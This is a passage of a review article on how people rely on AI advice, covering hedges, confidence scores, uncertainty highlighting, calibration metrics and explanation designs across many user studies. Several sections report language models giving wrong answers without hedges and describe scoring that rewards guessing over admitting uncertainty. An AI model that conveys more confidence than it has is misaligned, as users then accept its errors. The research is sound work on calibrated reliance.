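| Described | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Described, hedges on actual errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
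| Described, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

With the default message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones because they had almost no information to judge them by. Their mistake was to let confidently worded messages persuade them to accept nearly four in five moves from a system that was wrong nearly two times in three.

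A precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of correct moves almost unchanged. It contained no warning, and participants thought the AI sounded just as confident as before. The description helped because they could compare it with what they had asked for. If they had asked the AI to place a pink spiral and it reported placing a blue one, they could tell that something had gone wrong without being warned.

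Adding hedges when the advice was actually wrong cut acceptance of wrong moves by about another 21 points, to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of correct moves. They did about as well as people who could see the board. The evidence for the hedges is weaker than the evidence for the descriptions. The drop in acceptance of wrong moves only just reached significance (p = .049), and the increase in the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong moves stayed significant under only the more lenient of two corrections for multiple tests.

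No real system could place hedges this way, because the researchers used the answer key to decide where they went. In the realistic version, called self-hedged, the team asked the model to divide probability among the 24 pieces and added a hedge when the probability was widely spread. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well.

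Participants took these hedges as seriously as the accurate ones. They accepted correct moves 49% of the time when the moves were hedged, compared with 87% for the same moves without a hedge. They accepted errors that the hedges missed slightly more often than before, 62% of the time instead of 56%, which is consistent with people taking the absence of a hedge as reassurance. Overall discrimination did not differ significantly between the self-hedged version and the description alone, so these hedges did not reliably help and may have done harm. Whether hedging works therefore depends heavily on how well a model's own expressions of doubt track its errors.

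Participants judged recordings and said what they would do, but their choices didn't affect what the AI did next. In a live session, someone who doubted a move could ask about it and learn from the reply, which might make even badly placed hedges useful. But people might just as easily tire of asking, or accept a move they doubted to keep the session going.

### Confidence scores

With a confidence score, such as 80%, users can see how doubtful an answer is, not only that it may be wrong. Scores have good confidence calibration if, for example, answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Good calibration alone does not make scores useful. A system that is right on 70% of questions and marks every answer "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users choose between answers any more than a disclaimer would. To improve discrimination, scores also have to be higher for right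 answers than for wrong ones.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI suggestion marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles. They called a confidence label calibrated if it was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it was high for a wrong suggestion or low for a right one.

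Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from first to final answers when the label matched and by 2 points when it did not. Participants were following the labels. The researchers also measured under-reliance, where a score above 1 means that people who started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they switched to the AI's correct one. The score was 0.53 when correct advice was labelled "high" and 5.96 when it was labelled "low". A high label also made people more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

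The 20-point gain is best seen as the most that confidence labels could achieve on these puzzles. A "calibrated" label in this experiment always showed whether the answer was right, but even well-calibrated systems are sometimes wrong when highly confident. The 2-point gain also understates the harm of misleading labels. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles without help, so confident wrong advice had few correct answers to overturn. All participants saw the puzzles in the same order, and the matching and mismatching labels appeared on different puzzles, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the puzzles.

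Each participant saw a mix of matching and mismatched labels. Excluding the five medium labels, 8 of the other 15 matched, which is barely better than chance, but participants followed the labels anyway. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people partly sensed when a label was wrong, because they rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the label matched (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But matching labels also led to more correct answers, and people may have found those suggestions more convincing.

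Earlier evidence suggests that most people don't notice when an AI's confidence scores are misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those who worked with an underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. The overconfident AI also led to more over-reliance than a well-calibrated one (41% compared with 28%). People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they see enough results, but most of these participants thought the AI's confidence was about right.

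Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions, because users have to compare it with their own chance of being right. If the AI is 60% sure, a doctor should usually follow it when she would be right half the time and reject it when she would be right nine times in ten. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), showing the AI's confidence did not directly improve people's performance or how appropriately they relied on the AI. People relied on it wrongly more often when their confidence in their own answers did not match their accuracy, whether or not the AI's confidence was appropriate.

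A confidence score can also warn people about cases they can't judge any better than the AI. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations and fewer of the low-confidence ones, as intended. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

### Marking the doubtful word or step

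A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, only one of them doubtful. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer hides this, so some designers attach uncertainty to individual words or steps in the reasoning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these options in a study of 192 people. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them, and they could also follow links or search the web.

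One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer. A second saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw the words in shades of red, with darker shades for words the model had assigned a lower probability. The control group saw only the answers.

The most detailed display, which shaded words, made people agree with the AI more. People who saw it gave the AI's answer 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the control group. Agreement rose from about 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, and the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the AI was right. The display was designed to make people more sceptical, but it seems to have made them rely on the AI more in general. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement,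 and none of the three improved accuracy.

Bo and colleagues' highlighting had the opposite effect. On the bean task, it reduced the rate at which people adopted helpful advice from 0.47 to 0.30 and lowered their opinion of the AI's accuracy and usefulness. Neither experiment suggests that highlighted words help people identify wrong answers.

One likely reason is that the probability of a word differs from the probability that a claim is true. A model may give "physician" a low probability only because "doctor" fits just as well, and it may give a high probability to every word of a common misconception. A user who takes red to mean "possibly false" would check the wrong things. Bo and colleagues told participants that red meant uncertain but did not explain how the uncertainty was calculated.

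The three displays in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment also looked very different, and their scores came from different sources. The shading was based on word probabilities, while the other scores came from prompting the model to report its uncertainty. The researchers argue that this reflects how such tools work in practice, but the colours or the source of the scores could have caused the rise in agreement instead of the level of detail.

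### Whether people check

A warning that isn't specific to an answer can still help if it leads people to check a better source. Bo and colleagues asked their participants not to consult outside sources, so checking could not have produced the disclaimer's apparent benefit. Kim and colleagues let people search, and first-person hedges seem to have encouraged them to do so. Participants reported basing their final answer partly on their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. However, the group that saw hedges did not use outside sources significantly more overall than the group that saw none.

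A more informative display can lead users to check less. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw a score for each argument clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information. These participants seem to have relied on the display instead of checking, even though the scores came from the same model that had written the answer.

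Although they checked less, they searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, while the control group showed no significant difference. Checking less but more selectively could be worthwhile because it saves time. In this experiment, accuracy was about the same as in the control group, at 64.6% compared with 65.7%.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to sort the messages people typed after a chatbot's reply in 489,283 real exchanges. In roughly 369,000 of these, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users carried on without visibly questioning it in 71% of those cases. In the rest, they asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging").

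Users tended to check and challenge replies more often when the replies expressed uncertainty, and the link was slightly stronger for checking. This is consistent with the idea that hedges prompt people to ask questions, but doesn't establish it, because difficult questions may lead chatbots to hedge and users to doubt the answer even if users ignore the hedge. The records also don't include whether the answers were right, or whether users looked elsewhere without mentioning it, so we can't tell from them whether people questioned the answers that needed questioning.

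Biswas and Lin also found that users often had little to check an answer against. The chatbots appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of these replies, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. A user who took a hedge seriously would often have had to find the evidence alone or ask the same chatbot again.

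## Whether language models' own hedges track their errors

In the puzzle study, which tested one model on one task, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were only slightly more common on wrong moves than on right ones. Researchers have since tested many models to see whether any measure of their uncertainty predicts their errors, and whether the text users read conveys that uncertainty.

### Ways to measure a model's uncertainty

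A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among the more likely ones. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and take the largest as the model's confidence. For a free-text answer, they have to average the probabilities of all its words, and that average partly reflects how natural the phrasing is. Many commercial providers also hide these probabilities.

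Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. If 8 of 10 answers agree, the model's confidence is 80%. When the answers are sentences, software has to group the ones that mean the same thing. Ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 73%. This is easy, but few users would think to ask. Or researchers can study the hedges a model writes unasked, which every user sees, but they first have to turn the words into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings from 0 to 100 for thousands of hedged sentences and trained a small model to predict the rating of new ones. They acknowledge that one reader could reasonably take "I believe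 the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that Italian and Hindi speakers read the most tentative phrases in their languages as more confident than English, French and German speakers read theirs.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives its confidence each time.

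| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here half the answers have a gap of 10 percentage points and half have a gap of 20, so the ECE is 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

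AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and a lower score in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

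If the model had stated 30% and 20% instead of 90% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but its ECE would rise to 0.35. If it had stated 60% every time, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC would be 0.5. AUROC therefore better measures whether the scores can help users tell good advice from bad.

Terranova and colleagues compared the four methods on multiple-choice questions, using 23 versions of openly available models. The probabilities of the answer letters were best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, hedges, and stated numbers. On questions with four options, some of the verbal confidence levels fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess. When the researchers retested a few of the models without the options, the ECE was 0.54 for word probabilities and 0.49 for hedges. Both are poor, and chatbot users normally get free-text answers like these.

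### Hedges that models write unasked

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied what models write when nobody asks about their confidence. They gave five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for instance, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time, and answered the rest. Two raters marked which answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

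Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Out of every 100 answers, roughly 17 were hedged, of which 11 were wrong, and 83 were unhedged, of which 33 were wrong.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 6 | 11 |
| Not hedged | 50 | 33 |

A user with time to check only 17 answers would find 11 errors by checking the hedged ones, a small gain over the roughly 8 they would find by picking 17 at random. Answers without a hedge are only slightly less likely to be wrong than answers overall (40% versus 44%). A user who rejected every hedged answer and accepted all the others would still accept three-quarters of the wrong ones, and this strategy has a d′ of about 0.54.

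As with confidence scores, users have to consider their own chance of being right. The hedged answers were right 36% of the time, so someone who would be right 20% of the time on their own would still do better to follow them.

When models answered the incomplete questions anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated the model's assumption. A phrase such as "assuming you mean Geronimo" would have let the user spot a wrong guess immediately, much as precise descriptions did in the puzzle study.

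The 75.3% figure probably overstates how often errors came with no sign of doubt. The raters grouped words such as "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some "unhedged" answers had a weak hedge. The researchers also told the models to answer concisely and turned their reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, hedged more accurately when it reasoned first. The error rates are also not typical of everyday use, since half the prompts lacked a key detail and some questions came from a test built around common misconceptions.

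### Whether uncertainty words keep their meaning

If a model always used "perhaps" when it was 70% confident, a regular user could learn what the word meant, even if most people would read it differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 question sets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated each model's average confidence when it used each hedge. They measured confidence as the share of repeated answers that did not contradict the hedged sentence.

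Within one set of questions, each hedge reflected a fairly stable level of confidence. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new answers with a typical error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on a different set of questions. Different hedges also tended to reflect similar levels of confidence, so a user could learn little from which hedge the model chose.

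Most models' rankings of their hedges seemed consistent from one set to another largely because "no hedge" counted as one of the options. Without that option, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. With models like these, users can learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but much less from whether the hedge is "possibly" or "probably".

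Part of the difficulty is putting a known probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models the output of a simulated forecast and a list of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. A model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They did even worse at describing how certain the forecast itself was. Giving them the key figures directly, so they didn't have to work them out from 100 samples, did not solve the problem. The nine models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but most were small.

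### Prompting and training models to hedge better

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to hedge when it is unsure. Tao and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The instruction raised the AUROC of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut its ECE from 0.54 to 0.20. It had almost no effect on GPT-5, whose AUROC went from 0.50 to 0.53. Because "I don't know" counts as zero confidence in the AUROC, some of the improvement may come from models declining to answer instead of hedging. Newer models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

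The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge without being asked. They had it answer each of 200 questions ten times and used the agreement among its answers to assign each question one of five confidence levels. They then trained it on 8,000 examples that paired the questions with sentences worded at the matching level. The table shows the model's scores on SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, and on NQ-Open, a separate set.

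| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default wording | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Told to hedge when unsure | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Trained to hedge | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

On NQ-Open, the model's hedges were no better than chance before training but became a useful signal after it. On SimpleQA, training helped less than telling the untrained model to hedge, and the trained model still sounded far more confident than its accuracy justified. The method also teaches a model to match its wording to the consistency of its answers rather than their accuracy, so a model that keeps repeating the same mistake would learn to state it firmly.

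Another approach corrects the hedges after the model has written an answer, without changing the model itself. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that this consistently beat methods based on prompting. The corrected wording can only be as good as the confidence estimate behind it, and the best estimate in that work came from having the model answer repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute.

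### Whether training rewards confident answers

A common explanation for missing hedges is that people prefer confident answers and developers train models to give people what they prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would choose. Developers then adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If people can't check the facts and choose the answer that sounds surer, the chatbot will learn to sound sure. Terranova and colleagues cite Tian and others (2023) for the claim that reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores.

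Their results only partly fit this explanation. They compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning worsened the calibration of word probabilities and repeated answers, although both became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it improved the calibration of stated numbers and hedges, the opposite of what one would expect if tuning mainly taught models to sound sure. The comparison can't show whether the explanation is right, because tuning also teaches models to follow instructions, including instructions to report their confidence, so a model could get better at reporting doubt on request and still seldom volunteer it.

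Scoring rules may matter as much as human preferences. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and others that tests which count only right answers encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. The five models answered most of the incomplete questions, which fits this account, but the experiment did not examine how developers had trained the models.

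Marking mistakes can easily create such an incentive. Sadi and colleagues' raters at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, even though the rules said to count them separately. A developer who rewarded a model using those labels would have taught it not to ask for clarification. The two raters agreed, so the usual check on marking did not reveal the mistake. The team later corrected 247 labels for requests for clarification and refusals.

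### What developers ask of their models

A developer could get rid of unhedged errors by having the model hedge every answer. For the 100 answers in the earlier table, a user who checked every hedged answer would then find all 44 errors but also have to check 56 right answers. A user who rejected hedged answers without checking them would lose all 56 right answers. The AUROC would be 0.5, the same as for a model that never hedged.

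In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's written rules for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". They list unnecessary disclaimers and caveats as faults, and treat deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. They also ask that Claude's uncertainty be based on evidence and sound reasoning, since matching words to internal confidence would not help users much if that confidence were misplaced.

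Under the constitution, Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect users' right to reach their own conclusions. It says people can reasonably depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is, which is close to the aim of calibrated reliance. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of these intentions.

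OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* outlines the 2025 version and lists the rules "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Both are guidelines, which rank below firmer rules such as the one against lying. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (March 2026) announced tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. They say the tests cover default behaviour on honesty and factuality.

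In Sadi and colleagues' study, one of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 31.7% of the incomplete questions, and 80.0% of its wrong answers had no hedge. It is an open-weight model running at its lowest reasoning setting, so these figures may not apply to ChatGPT.

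## Explanations offered as open to challenge

A hedge marks an answer as doubtful but gives the user nothing to check it against. An explanation can supply reasons, and a designer can choose whether to include reasons for the AI's answer, against it, or both.

Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write two explanations for the AI's correct diagnosis of acute laryngitis. The patient was a seven-year-old boy with a fever, a recent cold, a changed voice, and pain in his right tonsil, under his jaw and in his windpipe. According to the supporting explanation, a hoarse, altered voice is typical of laryngitis, and the cold, fever and pain all fit. The counter-explanation began "While I think acute laryngitis is the correct diagnosis", then added that pain in the tonsil might point to tonsillitis or pharyngitis, and that laryngitis usually makes the voice hoarser.

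Both explanations mention the tonsil pain, one as evidence for laryngitis and the other as evidence against it. A doctor who reads only the supporting explanation has little reason to ask whether the pain fits another illness better. The counter-explanation gives the doctor a specific point to examine.

### Why a good argument can support a bad answer

Srinivasan and Thomason told GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each diagnosis, even one it did not believe, so wrong diagnoses also came with a confident defence. Ordinary systems don't get this instruction, but any explanation written to justify an answer may sound plausible whether or not the answer is right. Users who judge the explanation by its plausibility will then accept more advice, both good and bad.

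This pattern appeared in experiments before chatbots were common. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, reports experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

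In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, participants who saw explanations of which features had influenced the AI followed more of its correct advice and rejected no less of its incorrect advice, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples followed more correct advice than people who saw only the important features, but rejected less incorrect advice than people who saw no explanation.

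Showing users that an AI's evidence conflicts does not necessarily lead them to challenge its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that combined one assessment based on photographs and another based on specifications. Some participants also saw the two assessments separately. Seeing them made people follow the advice more when the assessments agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. Because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases, agreement was no reason to trust the advice more.

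### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations can help if checking them takes less work than solving the problem alone. Finding out whether 8,633 is prime takes a while, but if an AI says it equals 89 × 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm this in seconds. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations failed in many experiments because most of them gave people no practical way to verify the answer.

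*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats checking an AI's answer as a choice that depends on the effort required and the expected benefit. When the task was harder, people made more use of explanations, and over-reliance fell compared with seeing the AI's answer alone. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. The researchers concluded that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. On this view, accepting an answer unchecked can be a reasonable way to save effort, and asking people to be more critical won't help much if checking still takes a lot of work.

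Later experiments also suggest that the benefit depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles that required inferring a missing panel from a pattern. Participants answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer.

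After people saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their average confidence barely changed. The explanation then raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without making them more accurate; accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

The researchers then gave 80 other people ten logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, along with answers from an AI that was right on six. Each person saw one kind of support. "Corrected" in the table means the participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

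| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people agreed with more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which a general change in how often they agreed with the AI cannot explain. One plausible reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader can compare each step with the text. A verbal account of shapes in a visual puzzle is harder to check. Explanation quality also seems to matter, because the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study helped much less on the same questions.

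The result needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 people, and participants did not answer alone first, so their agreement with the AI overstates their reliance on it. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's errors, which is probably a mistake. Even with the best explanations, participants left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

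### Which explanations people believe

People may also look for the wrong signs of a good explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

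The researchers tested which features of an explanation predicted that the AI was right, and which predicted that players would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was, both rated by a language model. Players were drawn more to surface features such as quotations. Grounding in evidence from the question was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correctness and players' choices.

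Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one case, an AI with 95% confidence agreed with the team's answer, while another with 80% confidence gave a different one. The team correctly switched to the second AI's answer because its citation came from the question itself.

These results are observational, so they don't show that adding citations would improve decisions. For example, an AI may cite clues more easily when a question is simpler. Few answers seem to have depended on explanations. When players revised an answer, the researchers attributed 54.8% of decisions to agreement between the AIs, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge and only 4.4% to explanations.

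### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argued that the recommendation is part of the problem, because people fixate on it and stop considering other options. He imagined two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls Bluster's approach "recommend and defend".

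Miller called Prudence's approach "evaluative AI". For the boy with the sore throat, such a system might list the evidence for and against laryngitis, pharyngitis and epiglottitis, and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Miller intended it for important decisions that are rare enough that people have time to explore their options. All but three of more than 100 people at one of his talks preferred Prudence, but that doesn't show they would make better decisions with her help.

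Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea by asking 302 people whether houses had a low, medium or high price. They calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each option:

Weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the option is right ÷ probability of the feature if it is wrong)

Suppose 40% of high-priced houses are in a prime location, compared with 10% of other houses. A prime location then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of "high". A negative weight counts against an option.

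One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it, another saw only that evidence, and the evaluative group saw the evidence on all three options but no recommendation. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the average rates of agreement.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | d′ |
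|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 |
| Evidence on all three options | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 |

The evaluative group agreed with the model less often than the recommendation group did, by 21 points when the model was wrong but only 7 points when it was right. The evaluative group also gave more accurate probabilities for the three prices and took no longer. These figures don't measure reliance directly, because the evaluative group never saw the recommendation and nobody gave an initial answer, but they suggest that seeing all the evidence helped people reach better judgements.

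Evidence can mislead people in the same way as a recommendation. When the options start with equal odds, the model recommends the one with the highest total weight of evidence, so anyone who adds up the evidence will reach the hidden recommendation. For one house, the right answer was "high", but there was strong evidence against it and all the evidence on "medium" was favourable. In a follow-up where participants explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence on all three options chose "medium".

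Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. He scored them by the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, so lower scores are better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The evaluative group averaged 0.230, worse than the 0.200 for people without AI and the 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation, but these differences could be due to chance.

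Participants in the evaluative group had to click a button to see the evidence. Only 63% did so in every round, so the rest made at least one judgement without it. Each person made only four judgements, so the scores are noisy, and the AI was not much better than the participants at the task. The experiment therefore leaves open whether balanced evidence would help people who read it.

Benk and Miller's word experiment gives another reason to withhold recommendations. Recommendations lowered people's threshold for accepting a theme even when they could also explore other interpretations. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people working without AI. They took longer than people who saw only a recommendation (48.5 versus 28.9 seconds per decision) and were not significantly more accurate. A tool for exploring alternatives may therefore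 do little to offset a recommendation that is already on the screen.

### Questions put to the user

A system can also ask the user to find the weakness in its advice. It might ask the doctor what else could explain the pain in the boy's tonsil, instead of listing reasons to doubt laryngitis. This could make her think harder, but it also leaves her with more of the work.

In an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared questions that prompted participants to reflect on the AI's suggestion with five other kinds of support. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy, and the researchers suspect that they demanded too much effort. Only 18 participants received each kind of support, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites more encouraging earlier research, which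 found that questions designed to make users reason about a language model's answer helped them spot flawed claims.

### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason proposed giving users who trust the AI too little reasons for its answer, and users who trust it too much reasons against it. Their participants made 30 decisions in a row. Each time, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

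Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors chose between four possible diagnoses. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. The other, used only for science questions, was right 64% of the time and was overconfident.

When doctors trusted the AI more, they accepted more of its diagnoses, both correct and wrong. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

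The system then added supporting reasons when trust was 4 or below and opposing reasons when it was above 8. The table compares decisions made at those moments with the decisions of people who received no explanations. The ranges cover the two versions of the science task and the diagnosis task.

| | Supporting reasons at low trust | Opposing reasons at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the targeted error | 13–31% (under-reliance) | 10–23% (over-reliance) |
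| Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

Explanations worked less well when everyone saw them all the time. Always showing supporting reasons made doctors less accurate, and always showing opposing reasons made people worse at the science questions when their trust in the overconfident AI was high. Using both kinds in the same session, each at the appropriate moment, gave the best overall accuracy in the two tasks where the researchers tried it.

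"Total inappropriate reliance" is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate. It stays the same if acceptance of good and bad advice changes by the same number of points, and falls if acceptance of good advice rises more. This can happen when a very cautious user becomes less cautious, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a user with a d′ (a measure of that ability) of 1 follows 31% of good advice and 7% of bad advice. The user rejects 69% of good advice, so the total is 76%. If the user then follows 69% of good advice and 31% of bad advice, the total falls to 62%, although d′ is still 1. Supporting reasons at low trust could have lowered the total in this way, which would still be useful.

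On science questions with the accurately calibrated AI, forcing people to pause for 10 seconds after the advice also reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy when trust was high. When trust was low, the system instead displayed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before giving its answer, although it was doing no extra reasoning, and this delay did not help. Participants who saw supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the delay may explain part of the benefit credited to the reasons.

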